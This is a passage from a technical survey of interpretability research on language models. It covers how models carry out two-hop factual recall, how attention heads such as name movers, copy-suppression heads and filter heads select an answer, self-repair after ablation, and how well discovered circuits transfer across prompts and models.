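*Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) used Patchscopes, a method that works better in early layers. It copies a vector into a different prompt and lets the model continue writing. The new prompt lists Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung, each with a short description, and ends with the placeholder "x". The copied vector replaces the one at "x". If the model then names and describes John Lennon, the vector contained enough information to identify him.

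The researchers first removed questions that a model could answer from only part of the wording, such as "The spouse of the performer is" or "The spouse of Imagine is". They then read the vectors at the end of the song's name and at the end of the prompt. These are the average layers where each entity first became readable, for four of the six models and only for questions they answered correctly:

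| Model | Total layers | Bridge entity, at the end of the song's name | Bridge entity, at the final token | Answer, at the final token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 18.2 | 16.9 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 14.3 | 13.5 |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 35.2 | 30.7 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 12.2 | 13.5 |

In all six models, the bridge entity became readable at the song's name before the answer became readable at the final token. Other tests detected information moving between these positions, mostly in the middle layers. These results support the sequential view, although Patchscopes found the bridge entity at the song's name in only 46 to 75 percent of the correctly answered questions.

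At the final token, however, the answer became readable slightly before the bridge entity in three of the six models. The apparent order therefore depends on which positions researchers compare. The averages cover different sets of questions, so they don't establish the order in any single case.

*Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) offers weaker support from GPT-2 Large. For 100 two-hop questions, it found important MLP layers near the start of the network and another cluster around layers 17 to 22. The second cluster might carry out the later hop, but importance scores alone can't show what a layer computes.

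### When the second hop begins too late

Models sometimes answer correctly that Lennon performed "Imagine" and that Ono was his spouse, but fail when asked for the spouse of the performer of "Imagine". Biran and colleagues suggest that these models may identify Lennon only after the layers that could have supplied his spouse. In LLaMA 3 8B, the intermediate entity (Lennon in this example) became readable at layer 11.9 on average when the model failed, compared with 8.9 when it succeeded. Two of the six models showed no such delay.

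To test the explanation, Biran and colleagues took a vector from a later layer, put it back into an earlier layer at the same position, and let the model continue. This "back-patching" runs the information through some layers a second time without adding any facts. For 32 to 66 percent of the questions the model had answered incorrectly, depending on the model and position, at least one choice of layers produced the right answer.

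That is good evidence that the models had the necessary facts but could not always retrieve them in time. But the percentages are upper limits, because the researchers tried many pairs of layers and counted a question as repaired if any pair worked. A method that had to choose the layers in advance would probably repair fewer questions.

### Composition and comparison in small transformers

Researchers can test the explanation more directly by training a model on invented facts, because they then know exactly what was in its training data. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained an eight-layer transformer on 40,000 random facts about 2,000 entities, and on two-hop questions made from 95 percent of those facts. The other 5 percent appeared in training only as single facts.

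After about 14,000 training steps, the model had memorized its training data but answered at most 9 percent of new two-hop questions correctly. With about 50 times as much training, it became almost perfect on new questions made from the 95 percent, a delayed improvement known as grokking. After two million steps, it still failed on questions made only from the other 5 percent.

The researchers used the logit lens and activation patching to find out why. The model identified the bridge entity by layer 5 and used the remaining layers for the second hop, so it needed another copy of each second-hop fact in those upper layers. Storing that copy helped during training only if the fact appeared as a second hop in the training data. The bridge entity was readable even before the model generalized, but it had little influence on the answer then.

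A rough count suggests why the model eventually stops relying on memorized answers. With 7.2 training questions for each of the 38,000 facts used in chains, memorization requires

40,000 + 7.2 × 38,000 = 313,600 stored items

while two copies of every fact require at most 80,000. Training includes a penalty on large weights, which favours the more economical solution.

Comparison questions had a different result. The model learned the ages and other attributes of 1,000 entities, along with comparisons between some of them. After long training, it could also compare entities using facts that had never appeared in a training comparison. It looked up both values at the same time in its lower layers and compared them in its upper layers:

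Composition: e₀ → e₁ → e₂

Comparison: (e₁ → v₁ and e₂ → v₂) → compare v₁ with v₂

Neither value depends on the other, so one copy of the facts is enough, and a question that needs two facts doesn't always need two lookups in sequence.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, tested the two hops separately in a similar experiment. If the model was trained on a fact only on its own, it could learn to use that fact as the first hop of a new question but not as the second. When a fact appears on its own, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers only convert it into an output, so the upper layers never learn to look the fact up from a bridge entity.

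Zhang and colleagues then trained a model to pass its vectors through the same four layers twice. Accuracy rose from near chance to 97 percent when only the second hop used a fact the model had seen in isolation, and to 84 percent when both hops did. On questions in ordinary language, accuracy in these two cases was 79 and 66 percent. Like back-patching, this change lets the second hop use the layers where the model already stores its facts. It is stronger evidence than back-patching because it does not require searching for a successful intervention on each question.

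The long training may not be essential. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) found that models with shared layers could develop the same two-step circuit without it if they had enough examples of both single facts and chains. Similarly, when Wang and colleagues used 18 training questions per fact, their model answered 96.7 percent of new questions correctly before it had finished memorizing the training questions.

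### Answers that appear before the bridge

Pretrained models do not always follow this order. *Layer-Order Inversion* applied Patchscopes to GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B on questions with up to four hops, using only questions where the model correctly answered both the whole chain and each hop on its own. The table shows the average layer where each entity first became readable, with the bridge entities listed in chain order.

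| Model and chain | Bridge entities, at the end of the subject's name | Answer, at the final token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, two hops | 4.4 | 8.4 |
| GPT-J, three hops | 3.6, 5.2 | 5.1 |
| GPT-J, four hops | 5.4, 3.6, 8.2 | 9.5 |
| Llama 3, two hops | 4.6 | 10.1 |
| Llama 3, three hops | 4.1, 7.4 | 4.6 |
| Llama 3, four hops | 5.6, 5.6, 4.1 | 4.2 |

With two hops, the averages follow the expected order. With three, the answer appears slightly before the second bridge entity in GPT-J and almost three layers before it in Llama 3. With four, the answer appears before the first two bridge entities in Llama 3. In GPT-J it appears after all three, though the model answered only 42 of these questions correctly. At the final token alone, GPT-J's answer appears slightly before the bridge entities.

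Many individual questions are exceptions to these averages. In Llama 3, the answer became readable before the first bridge entity in 37 percent of two-hop questions, 46 percent of three-hop questions and 70 percent of four-hop questions, counting only cases where Patchscopes could find both entities. This inversion is more common in long chains but also occurs in short ones.

### Does an early answer mean an early computation?

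If "Ono" really is available before "Lennon", it must have come from somewhere else, such as a direct association with the words in the question. *Layer-Order Inversion* writes its mixture of step-by-step reasoning and direct recall as a sum over routes:

P(answer) = Σ P(route) × P(answer given that route)

One example question in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) is which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could recall the answer directly if its training data often connects her name or the Olympics with the United States. Checking that the model knows each fact doesn't rule out this shortcut.

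Patchscopes can also make an answer appear too early. Vectors from early layers often produce random text, which may include a common name that happens to be correct. To reduce this problem, the researchers repeated the analysis using only the 10% of outputs most similar to each question. The inversion then disappeared from the three-hop averages in both models. It remained for four hops in Llama 3, where the answer appeared at layer 5.1, before the first bridge entity at layer 5.9.

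Patchscopes also lets the model continue processing the copied vector. An answer that seems readable at layer 4 may therefore come partly from later layers in the new run, so it may not have been available at layer 4 in the original run.

The most useful evidence comes from an intervention that replaced individual vectors with ones from a run where noise had damaged the subject, and measured how far the right answer's probability fell. In GPT-J, changing vectors in early layers near the end of the question had more effect than changing those at the subject's position, but in Llama 3 it had much less effect. So the early answer seems to matter little in the model where the inversion is clearest.

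Given the individual cases, I would be surprised if models carried out the hops in strict order for every question. But these results are better evidence that models have an additional route to the answer than that they carry out the hops in reverse.

### Arithmetic at the final token

Arithmetic offers a cleaner test of order than language does. Darade and Thorat (2026) point out in *Represented Is Not Computed* that language rarely specifies relations precisely enough to define a candidate algorithm. The expression (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 does define one, with 21 and 42 as the natural intermediate results.

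*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* tracked these numbers through Claude Opus 4.5 with the Jacobian lens. At the final token, 21 reached the top of the readout at around layer 71 of 100, 42 about eight layers later, and 49 only in the final layers. Activation patching confirmed that the numbers mattered at these depths.

The sequential view predicts this order, but the steps overlap. All three numbers began to rise in the rankings together, well before 21 reached the top. This evidence also comes from a single expression. In another test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to evaluate 3² − 2 silently while copying an unrelated sentence, and "nine" again appeared in earlier layers than "seven".

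In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) studied how Llama 3 8B sums three numbers, A, B and C. A model could add A and B at the token for B, then add C later. To test whether Llama does this, they replaced the vector at each token with its average over many sums that had the same token there but different numbers elsewhere. The vector at B then still represented B but contained no information about A.

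The model needed no information about the other numbers for its first 15 layers. It then needed only layers 15 and 16 to bring the numbers to the final token, which could finish the calculation without attending to earlier tokens. This restricted version correctly answered 99.5 percent of the sums that the full model got right. Within those two layers, 5 of the 64 attention heads were enough for 95.5 percent accuracy.

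The model therefore doesn't need to compute A + B at an earlier token. Mamidanna and colleagues contrast this with factual chains, where the bridge entity appears at an earlier position and the answer at the end. Their result is compatible with the order seen in Claude, because that order also appeared at the final token. Llama 3 has 15 more layers after the numbers reach that token, and the experiment did not test whether A + B appears in those layers before the full sum. The model may not need an intermediate result, since it could add all three numbers at once.

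The finding also hardly extends to word problems or short Python programs. The restricted version correctly answered at most 2 percent of those that the full model got right, even when they involved only two numbers.

### Many candidates at once

In the sequential view, each hop usually has one bridge entity. Shalev, Feder and Goldstein (2024) propose in *Distributional reasoning in LLMs* that models process several candidates in parallel. Asked for the first letter of the colour of a banana, a model might represent yellow, brown and green in its middle layers and then raise the scores of Y, B and G.

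They describe the second hop as a matrix Q that depends only on the question:

a₂ = Q a₁

a₁ contains the scores of the possible intermediate answers, and a₂ contains the scores of the possible final answers. For example, if the scores in a₁ are 6 for yellow, 2 for brown and 1 for blue, a matrix that adds up the scores of colours with the same first letter gives 6 for Y and 3 for B.

The researchers tested this on 6,547 questions about celebrities' birthplaces, such as the calling code of the country where someone was born. They used the logit lens to score 117 countries in each layer of four models, then fitted Q to predict the final answers' scores from the country scores. From about two thirds of the way through the network, the country scores explained more than half of the variation in the answer scores on average. In the middle layers, the country scores predicted the final answers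 better than the answers' own early scores did.

A matrix fitted to real celebrities worked less well for invented people but still explained over 30 percent of the variation. So the mapping from countries to answers doesn't depend entirely on facts about a particular person.

In this account, the hops still happen in order. Scores for countries rise first, then fall as scores for the final answers rise. Within each hop, the model processes different candidates in parallel. This could make the order harder to measure, because the layer where an entity "first appears" depends on how strong a candidate must be for the method to detect it.

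Shalev and colleagues did not test whether the candidates cause the final scores, so Nanda's alternative, in which a general "Frenchness" affects both, could apply here too. Similar patterns have proved misleading in models trained to reason through internal vectors instead of text. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) found that comparison models could reproduce or reverse the patterns without the mechanism thought to cause them.

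### When the model writes its steps out

If a model writes "The performer of Imagine is John Lennon" before it names his spouse, Lennon becomes part of the input for the next pass, and the model can look up his spouse in the early layers where it would normally find her. Each pass then needs to complete only one hop, whereas completing the whole chain in one pass takes several groups of layers.

Results from the looped model suggest why writing out the bridge entity's name helps. In an ordinary transformer, Zhang and colleagues found almost no similarity between the vector for an inferred bridge entity and the early-layer vector for the same entity as a word in the input (−0.003, where 1 means the same direction). In the looped model, the similarity was 0.81. Training had made the inferred entity's vector resemble one that the early layers could already process. Writing the name gives the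 early layers such a vector directly, because the entity is then a word in the input.

*LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) distinguishes three explanations for why written steps help. The text itself might carry the reasoning, it might give internal representations more time to develop, or any extra sequential computation might help. Back-patching and looped layers show that more computation can help without any text. Text could still help in its own way, since a written name gives later tokens a fixed place to retrieve it from.

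Writing out its reasoning doesn't guarantee that a model follows a useful sequence of steps. Wang and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Pro, a leading model in 2024, thousands of facts and comparisons and asked it to work out how two entities compared, with three possible answers. Its accuracy was 28.7 percent when it answered directly and 11.3 percent when it reasoned in writing, mostly because it searched for a while and then concluded that the facts didn't settle the question. Most of the written reasoning that led the tested models to the right answer still contained invented facts or logical errors.

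## How is the final answer selected?

However a model gets from "Imagine" to Yoko Ono, it must give "Ono" the highest score at the last token. The readout claim would be wrong if that score built up without any component selecting the answer, or if disabling the supposed selectors made no difference. Researchers have found partial examples of both.

### How a head raises a word's score

An attention head can copy a word from earlier in the text to the end of the prompt. Its direct contribution to the score of a word w is

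contribution to w = Σⱼ aⱼ (xⱼW_OV · u_w)

Here aⱼ is the head's attention to position j, xⱼ is the vector at that position, W_OV is the matrix that determines what the head copies, and u_w is the unembedding vector for w.

Suppose a head puts 60 percent of its attention on "Mary" and 10 percent on "John", and that full attention to a name would add 5 to that name's score. The head then adds 3 to "Mary" and 0.5 to "John". Researchers call this calculation direct logit attribution. It leaves out any effect the head has on the scores through later components.

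### Mary or John?

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), the best-known study of readout, examines how GPT-2 small completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object. The model has 12 layers of 12 attention heads. Over 100,000 prompts, it scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3 percent of the time, with an average lead of 3.56 logits.

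A person could solve this by listing the names, crossing out the one that appears twice and giving the one that is left. The model does something similar. To find the heads involved, Wang and colleagues replaced what one head passes directly to a chosen destination with values from a prompt about three unrelated people, and measured how far the right name's lead shrank. Working backwards from the output, they found 26 heads in seven groups. The main steps are:

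1. At the second "John", several heads attend to the first "John" or the word after it, and record that the name is a repeat and where it first appeared.
2. At the final token, four "S-inhibition" heads (S for subject) pick up this information and change the queries of later heads, so that those heads attend less to "John".
3. Three "name mover" heads, which now attend mostly to "Mary", copy her name to the output.

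The researchers also calculated what each name mover would write if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring words more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head. Name movers therefore seem to copy whichever name they attend to, and the S-inhibition heads do much of the selecting by reducing the name movers' attention to John.

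If the model relies on repetition, it should make more errors when both names appear twice. Adding a sentence like "Mary had a good day" made it rank the wrong name higher 23 percent of the time, compared with only 0.4 percent when the added sentence was about John.

### Heads that lower a score

Two other heads in GPT-2 small attend to "Mary" and lower her score, which seems to work against the right answer. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) explain this by studying one of these heads, head 7 in layer 10, on ordinary web text. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict "love" again. The head's query matches the earlier "love", and the head lowers that word's score, which makes "war" more likely.

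The head's weights are consistent with copy suppression. For 84.7 percent of the words in the vocabulary, when the head attends to a word, that word is among the ten whose scores it lowers most. When the researchers removed everything the head does except copy suppression, the head kept 76.9 percent of its effect on the model's predictions.

In the sentence about the store, the head lowers the score of "Mary" because the name movers have already predicted that name and it appears earlier in the text. This makes the prediction worse in that sentence, but on ordinary text the same behavior improves the model's predictions by correcting overconfident copying. The S-inhibition heads suppress a competing name differently, by directing attention away from it before any head copies it.

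### The same head types in three larger models

Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, looked for these types of head in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. OLMoE uses about one billion of its seven billion parameters for each token. Each model scored the right name above the wrong one on at least 99.6 percent of 500 prompts. Xu chose heads by where they attend and replaced their outputs with averages. The table shows the resulting change, in percentage points, in the share of prompts where the right name was the model's top word.

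| Heads removed | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction heads | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Name movers | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| S-inhibition heads | −33 | −32 | +1 |

Each model depended most on a different type of attention head: Pythia on heads that attend to the previous token, OLMo on S-inhibition heads, and OLMoE on name movers. Pythia could still complete a range of years with a later year after its previous-token heads were removed, so the removal didn't just damage the model in general. Removing the same number of random heads from the same layers as the name movers lowered OLMoE's score by less than 1 point on average, but it lowered OLMo's by about 10, so the evidence for name movers in OLMo is weak.

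Counting top words can also hide an effect. Removing the S-inhibition heads from OLMoE left its top word almost unchanged but cut the correct name's average lead from 3.95 to 0.95.

The table probably overstates how much the models differ. Wang and colleagues identified S-inhibition heads by their effect on the name movers' queries, whereas Xu looked only for heads that attend to the subject, and those heads could be doing something else. Attention patterns can be misleading. When Xu removed the five heads in Pythia that best matched the expected pattern, accuracy on a task about which city a person lives in rose from 49 to 86 percent.

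Xu also reports that GPT-2 small prefers the right name only 57 percent of the time, far below the 99.3 percent originally reported. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) measured 79.7 percent accuracy in the same model. The studies used different prompts, so the 57 percent figure alone is poor evidence that GPT-2 small can't do the task. The results for the three larger models don't depend on that figure.

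### Adding up partial evidence

Comparing "Mary" with "John" shows how a model chooses between names, but the model also has to predict that a name comes next. OLMoE failed at this on about 41 percent of prompts, ranking a word that wasn't a name above both names. *Summing Up the Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) criticises the original study for leaving out this second part of the problem. It examines both parts for recalled facts, using Pythia 2.8B and prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of".

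They split each head's direct contribution according to the token it came from, and found four kinds of component at the final position:

- Subject heads attend to "Colosseum" and promote words associated with it, such as "Italy" and "Rome". They do this whatever the question is. One still promotes "basketball" when the prompt asks for Michael Jordan's country.
- Relation heads attend to "country" and promote many countries, without favouring the right one.
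- Mixed heads attend to both and make both kinds of contribution.
- MLP layers promote many countries, much as relation heads do.

Only the correct country fits both the subject and the relation, so only its score receives both contributions. With invented numbers:

| Word | From "Colosseum" | From "country" | Total score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 3 | 2 | 5 | 84% |
| Rome | 3 | 0 | 3 | 11% |
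| Spain | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4% |

Italy ties with Rome on the subject's contribution alone and with Spain on the relation's alone, but the two contributions together put it clearly ahead. Once the lead is large, the softmax gives the wrong words fairly little probability. If every contribution doubled, Italy's probability would rise to 98 percent.

Patching supports part of this account. Changing what the main relation heads contributed did not reduce performance on average, so their output doesn't seem to depend on the subject. Preliminary results suggest that it depends more on the subject in larger models. The facts came from a small, handwritten set, and a fact counted as known if the answer was among the model's ten most likely next words.

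The account also allows for some selection by individual heads. Some subject heads promote only one kind of property, such as a sport, and mixed heads favour the right answer. But the final choice can depend on the sum of the heads' outputs, in which case no single head has to make it. Nanda's alternative explanation of two-hop answers, in which "Frenchness" and "capital" combine to give "Paris", is also additive.

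### Picking the item that meets a condition

When the possible answers are in the prompt, some attention heads select among them more directly. In *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) gave a 70-billion-parameter Llama model a list of items followed by a question, such as which one is a fruit. Certain heads, which they call filter heads, attended from the end of the prompt to the fruit.

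To find out what these heads select, the team moved their queries from a prompt asking for a fruit to one asking for a vehicle from a different list. The heads then attended to the fruit in the second list. When the team patched 79 heads together, that fruit became the model's highest-scoring item in 86.3 percent of cases. It had not appeared in the first list, so the queries must encode the condition ("is a fruit") rather than a specific answer. The method still worked 80 percent of the time when the first list contained no fruit. Adding the queries for "fruit" and "vehicle" produced a query that selected items of either type, with 65 percent success.

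A second experiment tested the keys. After patching in the fruit query, the team swapped the keys of the fruit and an unrelated item. The model then chose the unrelated item 78 percent of the time, as expected if the head uses the keys to identify what kind of thing each item is.

Heads found using object categories worked almost as well for people's professions (84 percent), less well for nationalities (50 percent) and hardly at all for rhymes (4 percent). On questions the model had answered correctly, removing the 79 heads cut accuracy from 100 to 22.5 percent, while removing random heads left it at 99.6 percent. Similar removals had much less effect when the model had to count the matching items (90 percent) or say whether any existed (99 percent), so those tasks must depend largely on other components.

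How the model selects an answer also depends on the order of the prompt. If the question comes before the list, the model can check each item as it reads and mark the ones that match. Sharma and colleagues tested this by replacing the vectors at one item with vectors from a prompt whose question that item answered. They also replaced the vectors at the other items so that none of them had a mark. When they patched another question into the final tokens in early and middle layers, the model chose the marked item, which answered neither that question nor the one in the prompt. So when the question comes first, the model selects the answer at the items themselves, and the final token only has to retrieve it.

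### From an answer to a letter

Filter heads also matter in multiple-choice questions, where the model has to give the letter of the right option instead of the option itself. In a version of the list task with lettered options, removing 45 filter heads cut accuracy from 100 to 0.4 percent.

In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) used patching to find where models choose the answer letter. The choice depended mainly on attention in a few middle layers. Later layers then raised the letter's probability, and a small number of heads accounted for much of the increase. A model can therefore choose an answer before the layers that promote it, and well before the last layers shift to the next token.

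It is less clear how the model gets from the option to its letter. Sharma and colleagues review two studies. One found heads that attend to the line break after the right option, which fits Feng and Steinhardt's result that the vector at the end of an option can contain its letter. The other found heads that attend to the right letter and encode the option's position in the list, much like an ordering ID. Models might use either method, depending on the format.

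A wrong letter on a multiple-choice question also doesn't prove that the model lacked the answer. Wiegreffe and colleagues built an artificial task to separate the sources of error and used it to identify when a model learns the multiple-choice format during training.

### Choosing a role before a word

Sometimes a model can decide what role the answer plays before it retrieves the word. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied this with patterns of arbitrary words. After "cat dog cat" and "sun pen sun", the sequence "key map" should continue with "key", because the first word repeats (ABA). In other prompts, the second word repeats (ABB). Llama 3 70B got 95 percent of these right after two examples, and the team found three groups of heads:

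1. In early layers, symbol abstraction heads at the third word of each example attend to the earlier matching word and represent its role, first or second.
2. In middle layers, symbolic induction heads at the end of the prompt attend to the third word of each example and predict the role of the missing word.
3. In later layers, retrieval heads attend to the word with that role in the unfinished sequence and copy it.

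To separate roles from words, the team used pairs of prompts with the same answer but different rules. This is a shortened version with one example:

| Prompt | Example | Unfinished sequence | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | cat dog cat | key map | key |
| Second | dog cat cat | map key | key |

If a head at the final token carries the word "key", patching it from the second prompt into the original should leave the answer unchanged. If it carries the rule "repeat the second word", the patch should move the answer towards "map". Patching the symbolic induction heads moved the answer towards "map". To test the retrieval heads, the team kept the rule the same and swapped the last two words. Patching these heads carried over the word itself.

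Removing the most important heads of any one group quickly reduced the right answer's probability to zero, whereas removing the least important heads from the same layers did so only when nearly all the heads were gone. The patching scores came from just 20 prompts that the model had answered correctly. The first two groups also retained some information about the particular words, so the roles weren't completely abstract.

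The symbolic induction heads are mostly different from ordinary induction heads (their scores have a correlation of 0.13), but they largely overlap with the heads that produce function vectors (0.82). Like the pointer in a lookback, their output determines which word to fetch but isn't yet that word.

Models can also solve the puzzle without the last two groups. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained models the size of GPT-2 small on similar patterns. These models developed symbol abstraction heads but seemed to hold the two candidate words in separate subspaces at the final token. Later layers then rotated the vector, depending on the rule, so that the right word was where the unembedding reads it. The evidence for this rotation comes from following the vectors through the layers and from probes, so it is weaker than the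 patching evidence for the abstraction heads.

### When other components take over

Wang and colleagues tested whether name movers put "Mary" into the output of GPT-2 small by removing all three. The right name's lead over the wrong one fell by only 5 percent. Other heads that had contributed little before now copied the name. The researchers selected eight of these and called them backup name movers.

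They suspected that the cause was dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. But McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation in models trained without it. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, then measured it on ordinary text in several families of models. They defined it as

self-repair = change in the answer's score − change in the head's direct contribution

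If a head contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Self-repair varied greatly between heads and even between tokens for the same head. Sometimes removing a head raised the score.

Some of this compensation happens without backup components. Copy suppression is one cause, because when nothing predicts "Mary", the suppressing heads no longer lower its score. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39 percent of the self-repair in the Mary and John task to the two suppressing heads. Some MLP neurons act similarly.

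Another cause is the rescaling before the unembedding, which most analyses treat as fixed. Suppose that the contributions to a word add up to 6, that one head supplies 1 of this, and that the model divides the total by 1. Without the head, the vector is shorter, so the model might divide by 0.95:

5 / 0.95 ≈ 5.26

The score falls by 0.74 instead of 1, although no other component has changed. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for about 30 percent of a head's direct contribution on average, but they treat this as a rough indication. This repair is a side effect of the intervention and doesn't show that the model has a backup head.

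The backup name movers, by contrast, do start copying names. They also copy names in ordinary text when nothing has been removed. Rushing and Nanda suggest that several heads can do this job, and that the first to do it leaves a signal that the job is done. In support of this, giving the backup heads the vector that the name movers normally read made them copy names too. However, some kinds of head, including induction heads, don't seem to have backups.

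Because of self-repair, a head may be important even if removing it has little effect. In Pythia 1B, the name movers seem to help when the S-inhibition heads are missing. Removing the name movers alone raised accuracy by 7 points, and Xu concluded that they merely accompany the right answer. But removing the S-inhibition heads alone lowered accuracy by 33 points, while removing both groups lowered it by 53 and made the model prefer the wrong name on average.

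Rushing and Nanda think researchers can still find the main parts of a circuit, because repair is usually incomplete and a few components matter far more than the rest. Finding every part is harder. The 26 heads in GPT-2 small reproduced 87 percent of the right name's lead, but removing some combinations of heads left the isolated circuit and the full model with leads that differed by as much as 3.09, almost the size of the original lead.

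Redirecting many heads at once is a better test than removing one. Sharma and colleagues found that patching a single filter head was often too weak to change the answer, possibly because other heads counteracted it, but patching the whole group produced the specific item they had predicted. This is good evidence that the group selects the item in this task. The claim that a single head selects the answer is much harder to defend, even for the head that makes the largest direct contribution.

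## Does the same mechanism hold across prompts and models?

Researchers usually find entity circuits using one short prompt template and a few open models. Some results, such as the three kinds of pointer, carry over to other models, but others don't. For example, the matching of ordering IDs after a swap was clear in Gemma 2 9B but not in the Llama models.

### The same task with different prompts

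Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested how far a circuit depends on the template. Their prompts list objects in boxes ("The medicine is in box D, the rose is in box C") and end with a phrase such as "Box D contains the". They varied the number of pairs from two to eight, the position of the pair in question, and whether commas or full stops separate the pairs. For each variant, they scored the connections between components in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B and kept the top 5 percent as the circuit. They then replaced everything outside the circuit with activations from a prompt about a box that isn't in the list, and calculated

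faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(empty circuit)) / (m(full model) − m(empty circuit))

where m is the right answer's lead over the wrong ones in logits. A score of 1 means that the circuit reproduces the full model's lead. The score can exceed 1, for instance if the removed components were working against the right answer.

For lists of eight pairs, the circuits for the first and last pair had these scores:

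| Circuit found on questions about | Qwen, first pair | Qwen, eighth pair | Llama, first pair | Llama, eighth pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first pair | 0.80 | 0.27 | 0.97 | 0.52 |
| The eighth pair | 1.22 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.91 |

Qwen's circuit for the eighth pair also worked for the first, but its circuit for the first pair explained little about the eighth. In Llama, neither circuit could fully replace the other.

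List length had a similar one-way effect in Qwen. The circuit from eight-pair lists scored 1.98 on two-pair lists, but the circuit from two-pair lists scored 0.68 on eight-pair lists, compared with 1.06 for the eight-pair circuit. Punctuation also had a one-way effect, in both models. The circuit from lists with commas did at least as well on lists with full stops as the full-stop circuit did, but the full-stop circuit did worse than the comma circuit on lists with commas (0.53 against 1.10 in Qwen, and 0.47 against 0.65 in Llama).

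A transfer counted as a failure if the circuit scored lower than the target variant's own circuit by more than the noise from resampling the test prompts. Of 101 pairs of entity-binding variants, 28 transferred in both directions, 70 in one direction and 3 in neither.

The search sometimes found a poor circuit, so a one-way failure doesn't necessarily mean that the model uses two mechanisms. Qwen's circuit for three-pair lists scored only 0.41 on those lists, while its circuit for two-pair lists scored 0.82 on them. The noise estimate covers the choice of test prompts but not the chance that the search found a poor circuit. Failures in both directions are better evidence of different mechanisms, but there were only three. One of them barely qualified, with a shortfall of 5.9 points in one direction against a noise limit of 5.3.

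Rai and colleagues also measured how many connections two circuits share, using the Jaccard index:

J = connections in both circuits / connections in either circuit

In Qwen, J was 0.60 to 0.76 for neighbouring positions in the list and fell steadily to 0.41 for the first and eighth positions. Two circuits found on separate halves of the same data had a J of 0.58, and two random sets of connections had 0.026. This looks more like a gradual change in a partly shared mechanism than a switch between separate ones. The changing balance between pointers may contribute, but it can't easily explain the whole pattern, because the circuits for the two ends of the list differ most even though the positional pointer dominates at both.

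A circuit that scores well on a mixed set of prompts may combine different mechanisms for different prompts. In Llama, the circuit for addition scored −0.17 on entity binding, and the circuit for binding scored 0.12 on addition. Searching on an equal mixture of the two tasks produced a single circuit that scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on binding, but all but 2 percent of its connections came from one or both of the separate circuits.

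They therefore recommend grouping prompts by which connections matter for each one before searching for circuits. Across all their tasks, circuits failed to transfer between prompt variants in either direction in seven cases, and automatic grouping mostly separated the variants in those cases. In subtler cases, it was not consistently better than a random split.

### Circuits that recur and circuits that are specific

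A circuit should recur across prompts for the same task, and it should matter more for that task than for others. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) measured both properties for six tasks in five models. The tasks included addition, Boolean logic and school science questions. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they selected the 10 percent of components with the highest scores, Cᵢ. The task's circuit, S, consists of the components selected for at least half of the prompts. They then calculated

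reuse = average over prompts of |S ∩ Cᵢ| / |Cᵢ|

specificity gap = accuracy lost by removing the task's own circuit − average accuracy lost by removing another task's circuit

They did this once with attention heads and whole MLP layers as the components, and once with individual MLP neurons:

| Components | Median reuse | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP layers | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
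| MLP neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 points |

Circuits of heads and layers were very consistent, but removing a task's own circuit did little more damage than removing another task's. Circuits of neurons were less consistent, but removing the task's own circuit did much more damage.

Much of the first result comes from the MLP layers. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, of which 26 are MLP layers. A circuit with 10 percent of the components contains 23, and more than 90 percent of those in the Gemma circuits were MLP layers, so the circuits could hardly differ from one task to the next. In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components belonged to all six circuits, and 14 of them were MLP layers.

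The addition circuit was the one clear exception. Removing the components it did not share with the circuit it was compared with cut accuracy by 95 percent on addition but only 25 percent on the other tasks.

The low reuse of neurons is harder to interpret. Two science questions need different facts, so a model could follow the same steps for both and still use different neurons. Low reuse is therefore evidence that a model does not use a fixed set of neurons for each task, but the model may still use a common procedure.

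The scoring method also made a large difference, and in one comparison it affected the circuit more than the task did. Circuits of heads and layers from two different methods had an average J of 0.23 for the same task, while circuits from the same method had an average J of 0.56 for two different tasks.

### When do two models share a circuit?

*Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (Sheng and Fu, 2026) shows how easily an overlap figure can mislead. Sheng and Fu trained transformers to predict the next step of simple logical proofs, so they knew exactly which rules each proof required. They compared an ordinary model with one trained with 75 percent of its weights kept at zero.

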